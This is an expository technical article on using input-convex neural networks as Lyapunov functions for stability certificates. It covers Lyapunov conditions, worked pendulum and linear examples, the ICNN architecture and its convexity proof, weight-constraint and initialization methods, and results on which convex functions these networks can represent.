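# Input-convex neural networks as Lyapunov functions: construction, convexity guarantees and stability certificates

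## What is a Lyapunov function, and why use a neural network as one?

A Lyapunov function assigns a non-negative number, something like an energy, to every state of a system, and that number falls along every path the system can take until the system comes to rest. Engineers and mathematicians use such functions to prove that a system settles, for example that a pendulum ends up hanging still or that a robot recovers its posture after a push. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in the 1890s. It establishes stability without solving the system's equations, as Kellett (2015) writes in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, but someone must first find a Lyapunov function for the system.

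Researchers now train neural networks as Lyapunov functions. Since 2019, one design they have used is the input-convex neural network (ICNN), whose single output is a convex function of its input, whatever values training gives its weights.

### Stability, with a pendulum as the picture

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determines its future. For a damped pendulum, these are the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω. In continuous time the system follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x), and in discrete time it follows a step rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)). If the pendulum's mass, length, gravitational acceleration and friction coefficient all equal one, then θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −sin θ − ω.

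An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves once it is there. The pendulum has one hanging down and one balanced upright. By convention, we shift coordinates so that the equilibrium of interest is at the origin, x = 0. The origin is stable if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to it stay within that distance. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it, and exponentially stable if their distance from it at time t is at most k·e^(−λt) times the starting distance, for some positive k and λ.

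The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. When that set is the whole state space, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. A pendulum's hanging equilibrium is not, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there. A worked solution from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) identifies the exact boundary of the hanging equilibrium's region of attraction as the trajectories that approach the upright position and stop there. That boundary can't be written in elementary functions, and it is no longer useful if the friction model changes slightly. An estimate from a Lyapunov function should be less sensitive to such changes.

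### The Lyapunov conditions

The pendulum's energy, shifted so that it is zero at rest, is V(θ, ω) = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ. Its gradient is (sin θ, ω), and the chain rule gives its rate of change along a trajectory as the gradient times f:

∇V·f = ω sin θ + ω(−sin θ − ω) = −ω².

So the pendulum loses energy to friction whenever it moves, and we can show this without solving for θ(t). Lyapunov's method replaces the energy with any function V that meets the following conditions.

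Conditions on V alone:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V(x) grows without bound as x moves away from the origin in any direction. Only global claims need this.

The condition that involves the dynamics, or decrease condition:

- In continuous time, ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every x other than 0.
- In discrete time, V(f(x)) < V(x) at every x other than 0.

A function V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is a Lyapunov candidate. It becomes a Lyapunov function, or certificate, only once someone proves the decrease condition. We can choose a form for V that guarantees the first two properties without knowing anything about the system. The decrease condition is harder to prove because it depends on both V and the dynamics f and must hold at every state.

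A sublevel set is the set of states at which V is at most some value c. V never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts inside the set can never leave it, which is part of why these conditions imply convergence. For example, a pendulum released at rest from one radian has V = 1 − cos 1 ≈ 0.46, so it will never swing past one radian on the other side or move faster than about 0.96 radians per unit of time.

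The trajectory also converges to the origin. V decreases along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose the limit were a positive number c. The trajectory would then remain among the states where V lies between c and its starting value. That set is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin. Since ∇V·f is continuous and negative on the set, it stays below −γ there for some fixed γ > 0. V would then fall by at least γ per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and the trajectory approaches the origin because V is zero only there. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves the discrete-time version in the same way, with the smallest one-step decrease in place of γ. In that version V need only be continuous, since the proof uses no gradient.

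The growth condition keeps the sublevel sets bounded. The function V(x) = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is positive away from the origin, but its sublevel set at c = 1 contains the whole x₁ axis, so a state could go to infinity in the x₁ direction while V kept decreasing.

If V satisfies the stronger inequality ∇V·f ≤ −αV for some α > 0, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). When V also lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖², the state converges exponentially.

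The pendulum's energy does not quite meet the strict condition, because its rate of change, −ω², is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still at the top of a swing. Tedrake (2024) handles this case with LaSalle's theorem in his MIT lecture notes, *Underactuated Robotics*. If V never increases and trajectories stay bounded, the theorem guarantees that the system converges to the largest set in which it can remain forever without V decreasing. The pendulum cannot remain still at the top of a swing, so that set contains only the equilibria.

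If the Lyapunov conditions hold only near an equilibrium, they prove only local stability. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = ½x². Here V̇ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. Every state between −1 and 1 lies in a sublevel set on which V decreases away from the origin, so the whole interval belongs to the region of attraction. This estimate is exact because ±1 are also equilibria. In general, a sublevel set on which the decrease condition holds gives only an inner estimate of the region of attraction.

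Many systems also take an input u, such as a motor torque, so that ẋ = f(x, u). A control Lyapunov function is a candidate V for which, at every state other than the equilibrium, some input makes V decrease. For example, the state of ẋ = x + u moves away from zero if u = 0. With V = ½x², the rate of change of V is x² + xu, and choosing u = −2x makes this −x², which is negative whenever x ≠ 0. So V is a control Lyapunov function, and choosing u to make it decrease gives a controller that stabilizes the system.

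### A linear system in numbers

For linear systems the search for V is plain algebra. Near the hanging position sin θ is close to θ, and the pendulum becomes ẋ = Ax with

A = [0, 1; −1, −1],

where the semicolon separates rows. Try a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx with P symmetric. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so one picks any positive definite matrix Q and solves the Lyapunov equation AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. With Q equal to the identity, the solution is

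P = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1], that is, V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

This P is positive definite (its determinant is 1.25), and V̇ = −(θ² + ω²), which is strictly negative everywhere except at the origin. The cross term θω makes V decrease even where the energy is momentarily constant. At θ = 1, ω = 0, for example, V falls at rate 1.

The certificate also underestimates how fast the system converges. The largest eigenvalue of P is about 1.81, so V̇ ≤ −0.55V, which guarantees that the distance from the origin shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.28t). The eigenvalues of A show that it actually shrinks like e^(−0.5t).

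In discrete time the equation becomes AᵀPA − P = −Q. For x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) and Q = 1, this gives 0.25P − P = −1, so P = 4/3. In both continuous and discrete time, a positive definite solution exists for every positive definite Q exactly when the linear system is asymptotically stable, so every asymptotically stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function.

### A function that always exists and that no recipe always finds

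Nonlinear systems have an equally strong existence theorem. If f is continuous and the origin is globally asymptotically stable, then a smooth Lyapunov function exists. Kellett traces this result, an example of a converse theorem, to Jaroslav Kurzweil and José Luis Massera, who both submitted proofs in the summer of 1955. The usual proof builds V by integrating a suitable function of the trajectory's distance from the origin over all future time. This construction is nearly useless in practice because it requires the system's solutions, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid computing.

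Even for polynomial systems of some fixed size and degree, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the origin is stable. Korda (2026) proved this in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, using AI systems to obtain the proof, and so confirmed a conjecture of Vladimir Arnold. The proof translates any computer program into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) then proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that global asymptotic stability is also undecidable, even for cubic systems of high enough dimension.

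This result needs qualifying for homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree. A stable homogeneous system always has a certificate of a known algebraic form, and a program can find it by testing one degree after another. If the system is not stable, the program runs forever, and there is no general rule for when to stop it.

In practice people restrict the search to a family of functions. The simplest choice is to linearise, solve the Lyapunov equation and use the quadratic V near the equilibrium. The next step up is sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, and semidefinite programming, a well-behaved kind of convex optimisation, can look for coefficients that make both V and −V̇ sums of squares. Tedrake takes an example from the thesis of Pablo Parrilo, who developed the technique:

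ẋ₀ = −x₀ − 2x₁², ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₀x₁ − 2x₁³.

The solver finds V = x₀² + 2x₁², and one can check by hand that V̇ = −4x₁² − 2(x₀ + 2x₁²)².

Tedrake reports that the approach is surprisingly effective, but some positive polynomials are not sums of squares, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. A standard example is ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, which has the Lyapunov function V = log(1 + x²) + y². *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that no ratio of polynomials works for this system either. These functions fail because the solution, x(t) = x₀·e^(−t)·e^(y₀(1−e^(−t))), can make excursions that grow exponentially with y₀, and sublevel sets of polynomials cannot contain them. From x = 1, y = 10, for example, x climbs to about 810 before it starts to fall.

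Stable homogeneous polynomial systems seemed to have polynomial Lyapunov functions until *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) gave a stable cubic system in two variables that has none of any degree, though it has a simple Lyapunov function involving an exponential. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) discusses Matthew Peet's result that locally exponentially stable polynomial systems do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions.

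### Networks, and the trouble with an extra minimum

Neural networks offer a much larger family of functions, and they do not require f to be a polynomial. The Lyapunov conditions also suit training. Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* that stability is a property of whole trajectories, whereas the decrease condition concerns one state at a time. One can therefore train the network on sampled states, penalising it wherever V does not decrease, without simulating any trajectories. The guarantee follows only if the condition holds at every state in the region, which checking a finite sample cannot prove.

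The conditions on V alone are easier to build into the network. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) describes V(x) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(0)‖ + α‖x‖, where ψ is an ordinary network and α is a positive constant. This V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any weights, but it can still have dips where ψ(x) comes back close to ψ(0).

In continuous time, a differentiable Lyapunov function V cannot have a second local minimum at a state x* away from the origin. The gradient is zero there, so ∇V(x*)·f(x*) = 0 for every f, and the decrease condition fails. The low sublevel sets also split into separate pieces, and a trajectory in the piece around x* cannot reach the origin unless V rises on the way. In discrete time, a second minimum is possible in principle, since a single step could carry the state out of the dip, but f would have to make that jump.

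An extra minimum sometimes reflects a real equilibrium. The pendulum's energy has one at θ = 2π, where the pendulum can come to rest after a full turn, so the hanging position is not globally stable. In a trained network, extra minima are usually artifacts of the learned weights. *PolarNet* (2026) attributes a difficulty of learned Lyapunov functions to the lack of structural guarantees such as a single minimum, and proposes a network that has one by design.

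Convexity is another way to get there. A function V is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph: V(λx + (1−λ)y) ≤ λV(x) + (1−λ)V(y) for all x, y and all λ between 0 and 1. If V is differentiable, this is equivalent to the first-order inequality

V(y) ≥ V(x) + ∇V(x)·(y − x) for all x and y,

which means that every tangent plane lies on or below the graph. Put y = 0 and use V(0) = 0, and it becomes ∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x). For a candidate the right-hand side is positive away from the origin, so the gradient cannot vanish there, and extra minima, saddles and local maxima are all impossible. Jongeneel and Schwan (2024), in *On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions*, draw a further consequence from the same line: every smooth convex Lyapunov function, whatever system it came from, is also a Lyapunov function for ẋ = −x, the system that heads straight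 for the origin.

Convexity also guarantees the growth condition. If m is the smallest value of a convex candidate V on the unit sphere, then V(x) ≥ m‖x‖ outside that sphere, because V is convex along each ray from the origin. Only the decrease condition remains. Convexity alone doesn't ensure it, and requiring convexity can make it impossible to satisfy, because some stable systems have no convex Lyapunov function.

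## How is an input-convex neural network built, and why is its output convex?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. If the weights can take any values, the output can bend upward in one place and downward in another. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017) showed in *Input Convex Neural Networks* that restricting the signs of some weights prevents all downward bends.

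### The layers

Let x be the input, which for a Lyapunov function is the state of the system. The fully input-convex network computes vectors z_1, z_2, …, z_k by

z_{i+1} = σ_i(U_i z_i + W_i x + b_i) for i = 0, …, k−1, and g(x) = z_k.

The hidden-path weights U_i connect each hidden layer to the next, the passthrough weights W_i connect the input directly to every layer, and the biases b_i are constants. The activation σ_i acts on each entry separately. The first layer has no hidden layer before it, so U_0 = 0 and z_1 = σ_0(W_0 x + b_0). The last layer has a single unit, so g(x) is one number.

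The output is convex in x under two conditions:

- Every entry of U_1, …, U_{k−1} is zero or positive.
- Every activation σ_i is convex and non-decreasing.

The passthrough weights and the biases can have any sign. The most common activation, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), meets the second condition. So do the softplus function log(1 + e^t), which is a rounded ReLU, and the identity, which often serves as the last activation. Sigmoid and tanh don't, because they level off for large t and so aren't convex. Convolution is linear, so the same sign restriction works for convolutional networks, and Amos and colleagues point out that well-known image classifiers such as AlexNet could be made convex in this way.

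### The proof

The proof needs three facts about convex functions.

An affine function a·x + c is convex because it satisfies the convexity inequality with equality. Its negative is also affine and therefore convex.

A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. We call this the sum rule. Multiplying each function's convexity inequality by its non-negative weight preserves the direction of the inequality, and adding the results gives the convexity inequality for the sum. A negative weight would reverse the inequality.

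The composition rule concerns an activation σ applied to a convex function h. If σ is convex and non-decreasing, then σ(h(x)) is convex, because for any x, y and any λ between 0 and 1

σ(h(λx + (1−λ)y)) ≤ σ(λh(x) + (1−λ)h(y)) ≤ λσ(h(x)) + (1−λ)σ(h(y)).

The left inequality holds because h is convex and σ is nondecreasing. The right one holds because σ is convex.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Each entry of W_0 x + b_0 is affine, so each entry of z_1 is convex. Suppose every entry of z_i is convex. Then every entry of U_i z_i is convex by the sum rule, the only step that needs the entries of U_i to be nonnegative. Adding W_i x + b_i preserves convexity whatever the signs in W_i, because the added term is affine. Applying σ_i preserves convexity by the composition rule. So every entry of z_{i+1} is convex, and after k layers g is convex.

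The first activation, σ_0, only has to be convex, because its argument is affine and the left inequality above becomes an equality. *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (2026) states this relaxed condition, and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) uses it in its proof. The first layer may therefore square its inputs, but a later layer may not, because the square decreases for negative arguments. For example, if z_1 = x² and the next layer computes (z_1 − 1)², the output is (x² − 1)², which is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at x = 0, so it is not convex.

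### One negative weight

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 1) is a network with two hidden units. Both receive x with weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the weights from them to the output are 1 and w. The slope of f is 0 for x < 0, 1 between 0 and 1, and 1 + w beyond 1. Because f is continuous and made of straight pieces, it is convex exactly when its slope never decreases from left to right, which means w ≥ 0.

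| | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | average of f(0) and f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| w = −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If f is convex, its value at the midpoint, f(1), is at most the average of its values at the two ends. This holds for w = 2 and fails for w = −2, where f rises to 1, falls back to 0 and then becomes negative.

Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is convex exactly when all its output weights are non-negative, provided that every hidden unit depends on the input and no two units have their kinks in the same place. Where a single unit switches on, the network's slope changes by that unit's output weight times its input weights, so a negative output weight makes the slope drop, which breaks convexity. The theorem excludes shared kinks because the changes in slope from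 two such units can cancel. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which is convex despite the negative output weight.

In deeper networks a negative weight can be harmless even without such a coincidence. The example of Gagneux and colleagues is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − 1) + ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5).

The first term multiplies ReLU(x₁) by −1, which lowers the slope by 1 as x₁ passes zero. But the first term is active only when ReLU(x₂) is above 1, and then the second term is also active and raises the slope by 2. The slope rises by 1 overall, so f is convex. Non-negative hidden-path weights are therefore sufficient for convexity but not necessary, and requiring them excludes some convex networks. The requirement does remove the need to check convexity. To check an unrestricted ReLU network, Gagneux and colleagues need a numerical procedure that inspects the boundaries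 between its linear pieces.

### Why every layer receives the input

In an ordinary network, a later layer can recover the input from ReLU units, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This takes a weight of −1, which the sign restriction forbids. Without passthrough weights, the later layers of an ICNN would receive only z_1, and their outputs would be non-decreasing in it. Since ReLU units are never negative, g could never fall below its value at z_1 = 0, so the network could not represent even the convex function g(x) = x.

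Amos and colleagues added the passthrough weights for this reason. These weights can have either sign because an affine function and its negative are both convex. No other functions have that property, so only connections from the input can have weights of either sign. A connection that skips from one hidden layer to a later one needs non-negative weights, like any other connection from a hidden layer.

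Passthrough weights can also reduce the number of hidden units needed. The absolute value |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x needs one hidden unit, with hidden-path weight 2 and passthrough weight −1, whereas without the passthrough it needs two, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Direct connections from the input to later layers matter less on a bounded region. If x lies between −r and r, then ReLU(x + r) − r = x, so a hidden unit with a suitable bias can carry the input forward without any negative weight. This takes one such unit per input in every layer.

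### Convex in some inputs only

Some applications need convexity in only part of the input. Let x stand for the inputs in which the function must be convex, and s for the rest. The partially input-convex network of Amos and colleagues processes s with an ordinary network that has no sign restrictions:

v_{i+1} = τ_i(A_i v_i + a_i), with v_0 = s.

The vectors v_i then modify the layers that process x:

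z_{i+1} = σ_i( U_i (z_i ∘ [C_i v_i + c_i]₊) + W_i (x ∘ (D_i v_i + d_i)) + E_i v_i + b_i ), with g(s, x) = z_k.

Here ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and [t]₊ = max(t, 0) clips negative numbers to zero. Only the weights U_i have to be non-negative.

The network g is convex in x because each fixed s gives a fully input-convex network with its own weights. With s fixed, every v_i is a constant vector, and so is the gate [C_i v_i + c_i]₊, which multiplies each hidden unit by its own number. The hidden-path weights become U_i times these numbers, and clipping keeps the products non-negative. Without clipping, a gate of −1 would turn a convex unit into a concave one. A gate of 0 switches the unit off for that value of s. The factor that multiplies x needs no clipping because a linear function of x is convex whatever the signs of its coefficients. The term E_i v_i is a bias that varies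 with s.

For example, the function g(s, x) = [s]₊·|x|, where [s]₊ = max(s, 0), is convex in x for every s. It isn't convex in s and x together, because it is 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint (1, 1). Without the clipping, s = −1 would give −|x|, which isn't convex in x.

Amos and colleagues also proved that a partially input-convex network with k layers can represent any fully input-convex or ordinary feedforward network with k layers. Setting all the weights that involve s to zero and the gates to 1 gives the fully input-convex network. To represent an ordinary network h, they let the unrestricted path compute h(s) and take the output to be h(s)·x, which is linear in x.

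"Input Convex Neural Networks" introduced these networks for prediction, not for proving stability. The network g(s, x) scores how badly an answer x fits a question s, and the prediction is the x with the lowest score. Because g is convex in x, a search for this minimum can't get stuck in a worse local minimum. The paper tested the networks on tagging bibliography entries, completing photographs of faces from their left halves, and choosing actions for simulated robots. On the faces, the mean squared error was 833 with the paper's own solver and 872 with plain gradient descent, against 851 for a version without the convexity constraint, so the constraint did no visible harm. The robot results were mixed. The convex network scored 3,823 on a running task called HalfCheetah, against 2,910 for a standard method, DDPG, but on a walking task it scored 298 against DDPG's 1,604.

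### Convex in the input, not in the weights

The training loss is generally not convex in the weights. Take the network g(x) = p·ReLU(qx) and train it to output 1 at x = 1. For positive weights, the squared error is (pq − 1)². The error is zero at both p = 2, q = ½ and p = ½, q = 2. If the loss were convex, it would also be zero at their average, p = q = 1.25, but the error there is about 0.32. Amos and colleagues stress the word "input" in the name for this reason.

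Training an ICNN can end at poor weights, as it can for any other network. But the convexity proof doesn't depend on training, so an ICNN is convex even if it is badly trained or untrained. Training only has to keep the entries of the U_i nonnegative.

### Keeping the hidden-path weights non-negative

The simplest method, used by Amos and colleagues, is to take an ordinary gradient step and then set any negative entries of U_i to zero. The alternative is to store an unrestricted number t for each weight and compute the weight with a nonnegative function such as softplus(t). *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) also lists squares and exponentials. Defaults differ between software packages, and *ott.neural.networks.icnn.ICNN* in OTT-JAX, an optimal transport library, uses softplus.

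All of these methods give the same guarantee, but they affect training differently. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026) warn in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* that clipping partly undoes the gradient step and can slow convergence. They suggest a moderately higher learning rate, which often helps but can make training unstable.

Softplus has a different problem, which is that small weights receive very little gradient. The derivative of u = softplus(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which equals 1 − e^(−u), or roughly u when u is small. When a weight is 0.01, its parameter t therefore receives only about 1% of the weight's gradient. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, studied weights in the flat region where this derivative is below 0.05, which covers weights below about 0.05. The experiments fitted four simple one-dimensional probability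 distributions. On three of them, weights that entered the region under softplus essentially never left it. Under clipping, weights at zero kept leaving and returning, because the random choice of training examples at each step pushed them back and forth.

Siahkoohi's "lift" replaces the free number t with a learned offset plus the output of a second network that reads the current batch of training data. The weight then varies from batch to batch, which can help it leave the flat region. The sum still passes through softplus, so the weight stays positive. The lift fitted the one-dimensional distributions better than plain softplus in all 120 paired runs, and in an image-reconstruction task it reached the same quality about three times faster. In a task where no weight entered the flat region, clipping, softplus and the lift gave the same results. The choice of method therefore seems to matter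 only when many weights are small, which is normal in wide networks, as explained under the next problem.

### Why standard starting weights fail

Training starts from random weights, which standard schemes draw from a distribution with mean zero. The weighted sums inside the network then also have mean zero, and with the right weight variance (2/N for a ReLU layer with N inputs) they keep the same typical size from layer to layer. Non-negative weights can't have mean zero unless they are all zero.

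If we drop the minus signs from the standard weights for N = 1,000, the average weight is about 0.036, and terms that used to cancel now add up. By a rough calculation, if the sums in the first layer have mean 0 and variance 1, their mean is about 14 in the second layer and about 500 in the third. Every further layer multiplies the mean by about 36. All units in a layer also receive nearly the same sum, so they respond to the input in nearly the same way.

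Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, worked out how the mean, the variance and the correlation between units change from layer to layer when the weights have a positive mean, then solved for starting values that keep all three constant. A negative bias cancels the positive mean. The correlation can't be zero with positive-mean weights, and a correlation of 1 would make all units identical, so they chose ½, which they call rather arbitrary. For a wide layer with N inputs, the resulting weights have variance 1/N and a mean of about 1.85/N, and every bias is about −0.74. They draw the weights from a log-normal distribution, which keeps them all positive. At N = 1,000 the average weight is about 0.0019, a nineteenth of the value in the calculation above. Half of the weights start below about 0.0001, and a few are much larger.

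The scheme for setting the starting weights and biases was tested on image classification, using networks with five hidden layers and no passthrough weights. The weights were clipped after each training step. On the harder datasets, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, ICNNs with standard starting weights got stuck at a high training loss, with or without passthrough weights. With the new starting weights, the loss fell much as it did for an ordinary network. Shifting only the biases made the networks learn faster at first, but they then got stuck at the same high loss.

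Tuning each type of network separately narrowed the differences. On CIFAR10 the best accuracy was 55.6% with the new scheme, 54.7% with standard starting weights, 52.5% with standard starting weights plus passthrough, and 55.9% for an unrestricted network. However, all three tuned ICNNs had a single hidden layer and so only one set of non-negative weights, which gives the effect of poor starting weights little chance to build up. On Tox21, a set of twelve toxicity prediction tasks, the new scheme averaged an area under the ROC curve of 80.6%, and the other two ICNNs averaged 78.3%.

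Hoedt and Klambauer conclude that ICNNs don't need passthrough weights if their weights are initialized well. This fits the earlier calculation that a bias can replace a passthrough on a bounded region. However, they didn't test passthrough weights with the new initialization, so their results don't show whether the combination would do better.

The theory behind the scheme is approximate because it treats the sums inside the network as normally distributed, which they visibly are not. The correlation of ½ is also unstable in layers with more than about 17 inputs, so in practice it drifts toward 1 as the network gets deeper. Hoedt and Klambauer found that aiming for a lower correlation made deeper networks easier to train.

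Later papers have adopted Hoedt and Klambauer's initialization. *Regional Frequency-Constrained Planning for the Optimal Sizing of Power Systems* (2025) attributes the poor convergence of ordinary ICNNs to bad starting weights and uses their values instead. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) adapts the initialization to weights of the form e^t. If t starts with mean zero and a small variance, e^t averages about 1, which is hundreds of times too large for a wide layer, so the method draws t from a normal distribution whose mean and variance give e^t the right statistics. Hoedt and Klambauer had also managed to train networks with exponential weights, but found that clipping generally worked better.

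In Siahkoohi's image-reconstruction task, softplus networks that started from Hoedt and Klambauer's recommended weights did not train at all within the usual number of steps, while clipped networks trained every time. The recommended weights are probably too small for softplus. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, most of them lie far below 0.05, where softplus passes on almost none of the gradient. A stability researcher using softplus in a wide ICNN should therefore check how many weights start in this range. OTT-JAX uses softplus by default and offers Hoedt and Klambauer's scheme as an option, so it is easy to combine the two by accident.

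Hundrieser, Kong and Schmidt-Hieber instead change the architecture. In *Hyper Input Convex Neural Networks for Shape Constrained Learning and Optimal Transport*, they combine ICNNs with maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the proof above still applies. They report that these networks train more reliably than ICNNs at large scale and predict better when the task is to fit a convex function to data. They also prove that their networks need exponentially fewer parameters than ICNNs to approximate a quadratic function to a given precision.

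## Which convex functions can such a network represent?

An ICNN with ReLU activations can exactly compute any convex function made of finitely many linear pieces. It can also approximate any continuous convex function on a bounded region as closely as we like. But some convex functions that an unrestricted ReLU network computes with two hidden layers need a much deeper ICNN.

### From tangents to max-affine functions

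A convex function never falls below its tangents. If we take several tangents and keep the largest at each point, we get a convex function that lies below the original and touches it wherever we took a tangent. For f(x) = x², the tangent at t is 2tx − t², and it lies (x − t)² below the curve. Tangents at −1, 0 and 1 give

h(x) = max(−2x − 1, 0, 2x − 1),

which is within ¼ of x² everywhere between −1 and 1. Halving the spacing divides the error by four.

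The maximum of finitely many affine functions is called a max-affine function. We can approximate a convex function f of any number of inputs by the maximum of its tangent planes at finitely many points, using any supporting plane where f has a kink. Suppose f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning it changes by at most L times the distance moved. If every point of the region lies within r of a point where we took a plane, the error is at most 2Lr. A network that can compute every max-affine function can therefore approximate every Lipschitz convex function on a compact (closed and bounded) set.

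In *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018) proved that for any Lipschitz convex function on a compact set and any tolerance ε > 0, some ReLU ICNN stays within ε of the function on the whole set. They wanted convex models of robots and buildings, because a controller can reliably find the input that minimises a convex model's output.

### The maximum of three affine functions

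The remaining step is to compute a max-affine function with an ICNN. It uses the identity max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v, which we can check by taking u ≥ v and u < v in turn. For three affine functions l₁, l₂ and l₃ of x, we apply it twice:

- z₁ = ReLU(l₁ − l₂), so max(l₁, l₂) = z₁ + l₂.
- z₂ = ReLU(z₁ + l₂ − l₃), so max(l₁, l₂, l₃) = z₂ + l₃.

The hidden-path weights, from z₁ to z₂ and from z₂ to the output, are both 1. Only l₂ and l₃ are subtracted, and both are affine in x, so the minus signs appear only in the first-layer and passthrough weights. For the function h above, the network is z₁ = ReLU(−2x − 1), z₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 2x + 1) and g = z₂ + 2x − 1. At x = −1 this gives z₁ = 1, z₂ = 4 and g = 1, which equals (−1)².

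Each additional affine function in the maximum requires one more layer with one unit. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, count (d+1)m trainable parameters for the maximum of m affine functions of d inputs, the same number needed to list the m slopes and intercepts.

The theorem would fail if the passthrough and first-layer weights also had to be non-negative. A network F of two inputs with that restriction satisfies

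F(0,0) + F(1,1) ≥ F(1,0) + F(0,1).

*Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (Gammer, 2026) proved the mirror-image case, with non-positive weights on the inputs, by induction over the layers. For max(x₁, x₂), the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so F must be wrong by at least ¼ at one of the four corners, however large the network is. Chen and colleagues make all their weights non-negative but feed the network both x and −x, which has the same effect as allowing input weights of either sign.

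### Networks against lists of affine functions

An ICNN can be much smaller than the list of its affine pieces. The function ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d) takes d hidden units but has 2^d pieces, one for each choice of which inputs are positive. With 20 inputs, it has more than a million. Chen and colleagues state more generally that K ReLU units can replace about 2^K affine functions.

Gammer points out that the count is too high when the network has few inputs. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches on at a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs, and N hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most about N^d/d! regions. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than 2²⁰. So there is no exponential gap for a one-hidden-layer network on two state variables.

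With a single input, extra depth doesn't help either. Every unit applies ReLU to a convex function, which crosses zero at most twice. Each unit therefore adds at most two kinks, and N units give at most 2N kinks. This agrees with Hundrieser and colleagues' result that ICNNs need exponentially more parameters than their maxout variant to approximate a quadratic.

An ICNN with several inputs can approximate a convex quadratic with few parameters. After a change of coordinates, which the first layer can perform, xᵀPx is a weighted sum of d squares. If we approximate each square with k kinks, one hidden layer of dk units produces (k+1)^d pieces. With d = 4 and k = 10, the network has 40 units and about 240 parameters, and it produces 14,641 pieces. Listing the affine function for each piece separately would take 73,205 numbers.

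### How deep the network must be

An unrestricted network can compute the maximum of four numbers by finding max(l₁, l₂) and max(l₃, l₄) in the first layer and taking the larger of the two in the second. An ICNN can't do this because the second step subtracts one hidden result from another, which requires a negative hidden-path weight. The construction above avoids this by introducing one affine function at a time.

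*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ICNN needs exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers, however wide the layers are. The proof represents a maximum of linear functions by the polytope whose corners are the slopes of those functions. Adding two functions adds every point of one polytope to every point of the other. Applying ReLU takes the convex hull of the polytope and the origin, which adds at most one new corner. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the n-cornered generalisation of a triangle. A simplex is a sum of polytopes only when those polytopes are scaled and shifted copies of itself, so addition can't produce a simplex with more corners than the polytopes being added. The network therefore needs a ReLU layer for every corner after the first.

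Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) objected in *An Inductive Bias for Distances* that the 2018 theorem relies on narrow, very deep networks, unlike those people train. They replaced ReLU with units that output the larger of two inputs. These units can find the maximum of n affine functions by comparing them in pairs, round by round, without negative weights, so about log₂ n layers are enough. They proved that these networks can also approximate every convex function.

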